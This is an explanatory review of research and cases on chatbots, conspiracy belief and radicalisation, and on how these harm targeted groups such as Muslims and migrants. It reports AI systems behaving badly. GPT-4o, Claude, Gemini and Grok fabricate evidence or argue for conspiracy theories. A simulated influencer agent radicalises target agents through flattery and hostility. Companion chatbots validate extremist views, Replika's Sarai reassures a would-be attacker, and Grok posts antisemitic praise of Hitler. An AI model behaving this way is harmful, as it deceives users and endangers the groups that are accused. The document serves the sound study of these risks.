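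Soon after an event like the Southport murders, a model has few facts with which to rebut false claims. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could still reduce belief in conspiracy theories at that stage. Within 11 days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, they recruited people who believed conspiracy theories about the event. A debunking conversation reduced belief by about 7 points more than an unrelated conversation did, and it also worked better than a list of the facts known at the time.

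In the Trump case, where almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model's replies relied less on evidence and more on advice not to draw conclusions yet. This advice is useful after an attack by an unnamed suspect, but the effect was only about half that of the best results for older theories.

The researchers also tested whether debunking conversations protected people against the next conspiracy theory, and the results were mixed. When a second gunman was found near Trump two months after the first attempt on his life, people who had been through the debunking conversation were less likely to think that the truth about the new incident would stay hidden. After Kirk's murder, however, the conversations made no detectable difference to what people believed about a later attack on a church in Michigan. If debunking can't reliably protect people from the next falsehood, a misleading conversation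 may not reliably make them more vulnerable to it, though nobody has shown that the two effects are symmetrical.

In all these experiments, the researchers paid people to take part and told the model what to argue. Someone about to attack a mosque is unlikely to check the facts with a chatbot first, but the conversations could still help the much larger number of people who have heard a rumour and are unsure what to think of it.

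### Conversations that strengthen them

A dishonest chatbot could most easily mislead people who are unsure. In a study by Costello and colleagues, each participant named a conspiracy theory that they were uncertain about, and GPT-4o argued either for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version with its safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version of GPT-4o was about as persuasive in both directions.

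One participant was 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, this rose to 99%. The researchers then had the model correct its claims, and the participant's confidence fell to 10%. After such corrections, participants in general believed the theory less than they had at the start. But they got the correction minutes later, and a real user misled by a chatbot may never get one.

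Promoting one conspiracy theory also raised belief in others that the conversation had never mentioned. This is some of the most direct evidence that generated text can create a vulnerability, because it suggests that one falsehood can make people more receptive to others. But Costello and colleagues describe these analyses as exploratory, and participants answered the survey questions about other theories only minutes after the conversation. It also isn't clear that believing the Moon landing was faked, for example, would make anyone more receptive to a lie about immigrants.

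The researchers then told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. This cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points, partly because the model sometimes ended up arguing against the theory. The instruction had little effect on debunking. The remaining rise shows that a model can mislead people with true statements, for example by listing suspicious details and leaving out the explanation. The same technique works against a group. A chatbot could accurately describe ten real crimes by immigrants and still leave the reader with a false idea of how often immigrants commit crimes.

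Belief in the theory rose by 16 to 23 points after conversations with three of the four newer models, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It fell by 14 points with the fourth, GPT-5.2, which had mostly refused to promote the theory. Developers can therefore prevent much of this harm, but in early 2026 most had not done so.

Costello and colleagues also examined who was easiest to influence. People who trusted AI changed their minds more, while frequent users changed theirs less. Education gave slight protection. Race, age, religiosity and political views made no reliable difference, so there is little sign here that a dishonest chatbot would mislead some social groups much more than others. A conspiracy theory puts the groups it accuses at greater risk than its readers.

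How much the accused suffer depends partly on whether readers pass the theory on. In the last experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share who would publish a post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points. After promotion, it rose by 4 to 9 points with the three models that complied, but none of these increases was statistically significant. People seem to be more cautious about what they publish than about what they believe, which should slow the spread of generated falsehoods. But that caution wouldn't protect a tenant whose landlord believes a falsehood without sharing it.

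## Radicalising text and its consequences for groups

A landlord who believes a falsehood about immigrants may quietly turn them away. If the landlord comes to see them as an enemy, the immigrants may also face threats or violence. Sheng and colleagues list radicalising views as the last of their three examples. Language models can certainly write extremist text, but there is far less evidence that talking to one turns people into extremists. Almost everything researchers know about the consequences for groups comes from attacks that had nothing to do with AI.

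### Propaganda, planning and changes of belief

Radicalisation is the process of coming to hold extreme beliefs, in some cases including support for violence. Researchers disagree about how far the process has to go. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) defines it as adopting an extremist ideology or a conspiracy theory and increasingly building one's identity around it. *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020) uses a narrower definition from the Danish security service, in which the person also becomes willing to use violence. A man who spends every evening reading about a secret world government but is unwilling to use violence may count as radicalised under the first definition but not the second.

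Discussions of AI and extremism often mix up three uses of a language model. An extremist can have it write propaganda, someone planning an attack can ask it for practical help, and a person can talk to it about a grievance and come away with more extreme beliefs. Only the third is radicalisation by generated text, because the propagandist and the attacker already hold their views. The propaganda may radicalise other people, but the propagandist chose its content and audience, so it belongs with other malicious uses, such as fraud.

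The distinction matters for prevention because a chatbot that refuses every question about weapons could still spend months agreeing with a user who thinks women have ruined his life.

### What GPT-3 could write in 2020

McGuffie and Newhouse, who worked at a terrorism research centre in California, tested GPT-3 a few months after OpenAI introduced it. In their centre's earlier work, GPT-2 had needed 10 to 12 hours of extra training to produce convincing extremist manifestos, whereas GPT-3 needed only a few examples in the prompt. When they asked GPT-3 plain questions about QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a satanic elite, its answers were mostly neutral and accurate. After they gave it a few sample answers written from a believer's point of view, its own answers adopted that view. It could also imitate a forum of neo-Nazis encouraging one another.

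The imitation forums were the most worrying result because people often radicalise partly through a feeling of belonging. One propagandist could fill a forum with invented members and make a tiny movement look large.

McGuffie and Newhouse studied propaganda generated by GPT-3 but did not test it on readers. They concluded that the text could help to radicalise people because it had features that earlier research associates with radicalising material, such as a strong group identity. They recommended a survey to find out how believable and effective the text was. They also steered an early model with extremist examples, so their results are a poor guide to what a current chatbot writes by default.

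### Extremist text in the training data

GPT-3 could imitate extremists because its training data included their writing. *Beyond the pale* (Nikolaev and Mattheis, 2026) estimated how common such text is in Dolma, a public pretraining dataset of about 3 trillion English tokens. Much of Dolma comes from web collections that other models were probably also trained on.

Researchers took a random sample of 200,000 documents and used four language models to identify the extremist ones. Because people disagree about what extremism is, the researchers used three definitions. The British government's definition covers ideologies based on violence, hatred or intolerance that aim to destroy other people's rights or overturn liberal democracy. J. M. Berger defines extremism as the belief that one's own group can't succeed or survive without hostile action against another. Alex Schmid's definition is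 a long list of traits, such as being intolerant, authoritarian and willing to use any means.

Each model also applied all three definitions at once, which should catch at least as many documents as any one of them alone. Llama 3.3 failed this check, finding 1,356 documents with Berger's definition but only 1,262 with all three. GPT-4o mini then rechecked every document the other models had flagged. Finally, Mattheis, who studies extremist speech, read 30 of the documents that had passed both stages, ten for each definition.

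| Mattheis's judgement | British government's definition | Berger's definition | Schmid's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Hate speech without an extremist narrative | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Politics from outside the West, unclear without more context | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Something else, such as a news report | 4 | 4 | 2 |

About half of the 30 documents were extremist or hateful. Gemma 4, the most cautious of the four models, had flagged 217 documents that GPT-4o mini confirmed, so Nikolaev and Mattheis estimated the total at roughly 100, or 1 in 2,000 documents. At that rate, the approximately 5 billion documents in Dolma that aren't computer code would include 2.5 million extremist or hateful ones. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, there would be 250,000.

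They call this a lower bound because they had no good way to find the extremist documents the models missed. But the halving depends on one person's reading of 30 texts, and with so few, the true share could be anywhere from about a third to 70%. The estimate also includes hate speech. Counting only the documents with an extremist narrative would bring the rate closer to 1 in 3,000.

Nine of the ten extremist texts were right-wing and one was left-wing. None was jihadist, possibly because online platforms are stricter about removing material from banned terrorist organisations. Muslims therefore appeared in this sample as targets of hatred, and none of the texts was aimed at recruiting them.

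The study doesn't show what a model trained on Dolma will write, and later training can suppress much of what a model has learned. A model that has never seen an extremist slogan might not detect one when a user repeats it. Nikolaev and Mattheis leave open whether developers should delete extremist text or keep it with an explanation of its context.

### Two ways to radicalise a simulated person

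A chatbot could make someone more extreme by reinforcing a belief they already hold or by promoting a new one. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) compared these routes, which they call resonance and persuasion. They used one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the influencer and another as the target. The target played one of 3,309 people, each based on the age, religion, politics and other attributes of a real respondent to an American survey.

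The influencer first asked questions until it found a belief that mattered to the target, for instance that retirement improves people's lives. The target also chose a belief it considered unimportant from a list that included "Mountains are more inspiring than beaches". The two models then talked for 30 turns. The influencer tried to make the important belief more extreme in the resonance condition and the unimportant one more extreme in the persuasion condition. In the control conversations, it discussed the same beliefs neutrally.

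Every five turns, the researchers asked the target how important the belief was and how warmly it felt towards supporters and opponents. They also asked how much money and time it would give to the cause, whether it accepted violent protest, and whether it would go to war. To compare the routes on each measure, they calculated

$$\Delta = (R_U - R_C) - (P_U - P_C)$$

where $R$ is the average answer under resonance, $P$ is the average under persuasion, $U$ marks the conversations in which the influencer could use any tactic, and $C$ marks the neutral ones. If resonance raised a score from 4.0 to 4.6, for example, and persuasion raised one from 2.0 to 2.3, $\Delta$ would be 0.3.

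Both routes made the targets more extreme on all six measures, and resonance had the larger effect on each. Under persuasion, acceptance of violent protest fell at first, and a small difference from the neutral conversations appeared only after about ten turns. Under resonance, targets that became more extreme about an important belief also became more extreme about a similar one, while their answers about the unimportant belief stayed low. This makes it less likely that the targets were drifting towards higher numbers on every question.

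Seckin and colleagues also compared influence tactics under resonance:

- stirring up emotion
- offering emotional support
- telling targets that they could make a difference
- agreeing with them
- flattering them
- criticising their opponents
- making claims without checking whether they were true

All of the approaches worked better than neutral conversation, but none was best on every measure. Criticising opponents had the largest effect on acceptance of violence and on how much time targets would give. It seemed to have less effect on how targets felt about supporters and opponents, but this was because some of the models had confused the two groups.

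### Why simulated targets can't stand in for people

Seckin and colleagues write that their study is about the weaknesses of AI agents, not those of people, and their results give good reason to take this limit seriously. The target agents became more willing to go to war over beliefs as trivial as mountains being more inspiring than beaches. Hardly any person would, however long they talked to a chatbot, so the model was probably not imitating a person. It may have been following the conversation's increasingly fervent tone, as a model trained to continue text is likely to do.

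The target also gives up nothing when it writes a number, unlike a person who promises ten hours a week to a cause. Some targets replied that they were AI and had no time or money to give. Rewording the question about war also changed the results.

The sample size of 3,309 can also be misleading. It counts descriptions given to one model, Llama, so it makes the estimate of that model's behaviour more precise but adds no evidence about people. The main results held for two other open language models, which suggests that they aren't specific to Llama, but this isn't evidence about people either.

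The experiment suggests testing whether resonance is also the stronger route in people. If it is, a chatbot's effect on people depends on their existing beliefs, and those who already have a grievance are most at risk.

### How chatbots answer people with extreme views

Dukić and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism, tested whether real products reinforce such grievances. Two analysts posed as users who were curious about an extremist idea, already believed it, or wanted to act on it. They collected 1,800 responses about Jews, migrants and women from ten chatbots, and scored each one's risk from 1 to 5.

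Arya, a chatbot from the far-right social network Gab, had the worst results, with 162 high-risk responses out of 180. For the nine mainstream chatbots, the rate was about 1 in 30. These rarely encouraged harm outright, but Nomi and Replika, two apps that offer users an artificial friend or partner, validated the user's views without challenge in 49% and 42% of their responses. Only Claude consistently calmed conversations down.

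The mainstream chatbots protected some groups less than others. They clearly opposed the user in 61% of responses about Jews, 56% about migrants and 49% about women. In responses to misogyny, they were more likely to set out several points of view without rejecting the hateful one.

The average risk for the mainstream chatbots rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end. The method may partly explain this rise, because the analysts pressed harder wherever a chatbot had begun to agree with them. Ordinary users with a grievance might do the same, but probably less skilfully. Because the users were analysts playing a part, the study also can't show that any of these responses changed anyone's beliefs. Dukić and colleagues acknowledge that little data connects such conversations to what people go on to do.

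### Experiments with real people

No published experiment seems to have shown that a conversation with a language model made people support violence. Researchers could hardly run such an experiment, because they would have to try to turn participants into extremists.

The closest evidence on reinforcement comes from three experiments with 3,285 people, reported by Steve Rathje and colleagues in 2025. After short conversations about politics with a sycophantic chatbot, people held more extreme views and felt more certain of them. Chatbots that disagreed with them had the opposite effect. This is much better evidence than any simulation, but "more extreme" here means something like moving from agreeing with a policy to strongly agreeing with it, and strong agreement is common among people who pose no danger to anyone.

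Models may have a different effect when they aren't told to flatter users. *DeliberationBench* (2026) measured how 4,088 conversations with six models changed people's beliefs on a wide range of topics. The changes tended to resemble those in deliberative polls, in which members of the public learn about an issue and discuss it together. This was true within political parties and among people who had started with similar attitudes. The chatbots don't appear to have driven each side towards its own extreme, although a ten-minute conversation about an issue chosen by researchers is very different from months of talking about a personal grievance.

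Experiments can at least measure support for violence. After Charlie Kirk's murder, Costello and colleagues asked participants how justified it was for members of their own party to use violence, threaten the other party's leaders or frighten ordinary opponents online. They included these questions because believing a conspiracy theory about an assassination could plausibly make people more willing to accept violence. But the chatbot in their experiment argued against conspiracy theories, so the results couldn't show whether a chatbot that argues for them makes people more accepting of violence. Researchers could ask the same questions in studies of ordinary chatbot use, without trying to radicalise anyone.

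### The Windsor Castle intruder

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He said he was there to kill the Queen. He had exchanged long messages about his plan with Sarai, a chatbot companion he had created on Replika. Dukić and colleagues treat this as a paradigm case of radicalisation by chatbot, in which sustained conversation turned a private fantasy into a belief that the killing was moral.

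The order of events doesn't fit that description well. Chail had been acting on his plan for months before he joined Replika, so the chatbot can't have given him the idea. According to Hilliard's (2023) sentencing remarks in *R v Chail*, Chail said he had conceived the plan in early 2021, mainly as revenge for a massacre by British troops in Amritsar in 1919. That spring he applied for military and police jobs, partly to get closer to the royal family. He bought the crossbow in November and joined Replika on 2 December, 23 days before his arrest.

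The chatbot, Sarai, may still have strengthened Chail's resolve. When he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, Sarai reassured him that he could. A psychiatrist who treated him thought that his loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts made him particularly vulnerable to its encouragement. Another psychiatrist, instructed by the prosecution, disagreed with much of the diagnosis but also thought that the chatbot might have bolstered his intentions. By Christmas, Chail was psychotic and believed that he and Sarai would be together after death, which he later called quite a big motive.

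But Sarai had also told him that his purpose was to live. Chail told police that he remembered this in the castle grounds and gave himself up because of it, and Hilliard accepted that account. The chatbot may therefore have both encouraged the attack and helped to prevent it. Chail's state of mind also affected how strongly the chatbot influenced him, since his troubles began before he joined Replika.

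The case has influenced policy even though it is weak evidence of radicalisation. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, warned that chatbots could radicalise people. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, published an article questioning whether he had enough evidence.

### Grok, an airport and twelve plots

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, praised Hitler in public posts, called itself "MechaHitler" and associated Jewish surnames with hatred of white people. Its developer, xAI, deleted posts and apologised. The company said that a change to the software around the model had made Grok echo the tone of other people's posts, including extremist ones, for 16 hours. Dukić and colleagues later tested Grok 4, a newer version, which firmly opposed the user in most of its responses.

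The posts were a representational harm to Jews, but nobody seems to have measured whether they changed anyone's beliefs. Many readers were probably appalled, while some who already hated Jews enjoyed seeing a famous chatbot repeat their views. Because the fault began and ended at known times, X could have compared what users wrote before and after seeing the posts with what was written by similar users who never saw them.

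The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* describes a US lawsuit about Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida who began using Google's Gemini in August 2025 for ordinary tasks such as planning trips. His family claims that Gemini convinced him that federal agents were watching him and sent him to Miami International Airport to carry out an attack. He found no target there and died by suicide soon afterwards. Google said the conversations were part of a long role-play.

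If the family's account is right, the chatbot created the belief, which it can't have done in the Windsor case. No court has established this, and determining who introduced each idea would require the full conversations. The alleged delusion was about a conspiracy against Gavalas and wasn't directed at any social group.

Collections of cases have a different limitation. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, examines twelve violent plots in Europe and North America in which people used chatbots. It concentrates on how AI helps terrorists prepare attacks, so it is evidence about practical help, not about whether chatbots change people's beliefs. Most people who ask for help with an attack have presumably already decided that violence is justified.

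The twelve plots show that people have used chatbots to plan attacks. We can't tell from them how often chatbots make people violent, because the collection leaves out people who used a chatbot and planned nothing, and people who planned an attack without one. To learn about radicalisation, researchers would need the plotters' conversations from before they had a plan.

### Hostility towards the targeted group

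People with extreme views can harm a group without attacking anyone. A manager who has come to believe that migrants are invaders can stop interviewing them for jobs, and people like this manager probably far outnumber terrorists. None of the chatbot studies tracked whether users later made decisions like these.

Research on social media shows that text can lead to harm. Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that when hostility to refugees rose on Facebook in Germany, attacks on refugees increased most in towns where more people used Facebook. The difference between towns shrank during internet and Facebook outages, which is hard to explain unless the posts contributed to the attacks. But people wrote those posts for one another, and readers could see that their neighbours agreed. A private chatbot can't offer that encouragement, though it can be available at any time.

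### Suspicion of people who resemble the attacker

An attack can also harm people who have something in common with the attacker, or who are wrongly thought to. The FBI recorded 28 anti-Muslim hate crime incidents in 2000 and 481 in 2001, the year of the September 11 attacks. Four days after the attacks, a gunman in Arizona murdered Balbir Singh Sodhi, a Sikh he had mistaken for a Muslim.

In 2007, Neeraj Kaushal, Robert Kaestner and Cordelia Reimers studied how the September 2001 attacks affected the work and earnings of Arab and Muslim men in the United States. They used a large American survey that doesn't record religion, so they identified these men by the countries that they or their parents came from. After the attacks, the men's wages and weekly earnings fell by 9% to 11%, while their employment and hours of work hardly changed. There was some evidence that earnings fell more in places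 with more hate crime. The men also became less likely to move house within their state, which may have made it harder to find better jobs.

This is the kind of allocational harm that Sheng and colleagues meant, and it affected men who had done nothing wrong. Discrimination may not have caused all of it, since something else may have affected the jobs these men did. The effect may also depend on the country. Olof Åslund and Dan-Olof Rooth found that Swedes' attitudes to some minorities worsened after the same attacks, but that unemployed people from the Middle East found work about as easily as before.

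Some of the damage can last. Eric Gould and Esteban Klor compared American states and found that Muslim immigrants later spoke worse English and were more likely to marry within their own community in the states where hate crimes against Muslims had risen most after 2001. Muslim immigrant women in those states were also less likely to work. Other people may then accuse Muslims of refusing to integrate, a stereotype that the hate crimes helped make look true.

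Not every group suffers for the violence of its extremists. After a white supremacist from Australia murdered 51 Muslims in Christchurch in 2019, probably few employers became wary of white Australians. Erin Kearns and colleagues found that terrorist attacks by Muslims in the United States between 2006 and 2015 received 357% more press coverage than other attacks, after controlling for factors such as the number of deaths. A chatbot that radicalised people of every background equally often would therefore still do more harm to minorities, because the public is quicker to blame them.

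Unlike most harm from generated text, the harm that radicalising text does to groups doesn't depend on how many people read it. If a chatbot radicalised one person who then carried out a notorious attack, millions of people in the attacker's group who had never used it could come under suspicion. Nobody has traced such a backlash to generated text. September 11 is also an extreme comparison, and a smaller attack would probably have a much smaller effect on the group's earnings.

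### When filters and monitoring add to the suspicion

Developers can reduce these risks by removing extremist text from training data, but a crude filter also removes a lot of other text. Of the 30 documents Mattheis read, four were about politics outside the West, and even an expert couldn't tell without more context whether they were extremist. An automatic filter would have deleted all four, along with four news reports about extremism.

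Filters for offensive language have already affected groups unequally. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a collection of web text whose developers had removed every page containing a word on a blocklist. This removed about 42% of the documents in African American English and 6% of those in white-aligned English. A broad extremism filter could likewise remove text by Muslims writing about jihad in its religious sense, or by Kurdish or Palestinian activists writing about a conflict. A model trained on the filtered text would then learn about these people mostly from what others write about them.

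Monitoring conversations can do more direct harm. Pressure to monitor them grew after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. Windeler and Rice report in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* that the attacker allegedly used ChatGPT for planning, and that OpenAI didn't contact local police although its safety team had recommended doing so. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that OpenAI had banned the attacker but had seen no "credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold for going to the police. OpenAI has since promised stronger detection.

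Dukić and colleagues want companies to refer some users for help before they reach that threshold. Earlier referrals could reach people like Chail while they can still change their minds, but would also affect many more people who pose no danger. Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 10 million users are planning violence, and that a detector finds 90 of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users. It would flag about 10,000 harmless people, so more than 99% of its alarms would be false.

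If a religious minority makes up 5% of users and the detector wrongly flags its members three times as often as other users, perhaps because it misreads prayers or Arabic phrases, the minority will account for about 14% of the false alarms. Police who looked only at a list of flagged users might conclude that the minority was unusually dangerous. Israeli police arrested a man over a mistranslated "good morning". He could explain what he had written, but someone on a list of suspicious users may never learn that the list exists.

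People may also avoid asking about extremism if they fear being watched. Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped suddenly in June 2013, when newspapers revealed the extent of American surveillance. A young Muslim who wants to know why a preacher's argument is wrong may decide it is safer not to ask a chatbot. That would be a loss, because conversations with chatbots can weaken conspiracy beliefs, and the preacher would still be available to talk to.

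There is no agreed line between venting and danger. In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026), Mackenzie Rice describes a test of 11 chatbots that includes conversations about personal grievances. The human judges often disagree about how much risk is acceptable, so a majority decides whether a chatbot fails a conversation. That standard is reasonable for a chatbot's replies, since the worst result of a mistake is an overcautious answer. A report to the police can harm an innocent user much more, so before making one, companies should find out how often their detectors wrongly flag members of different groups, and have someone who understands the user's language and religion read the conversation.
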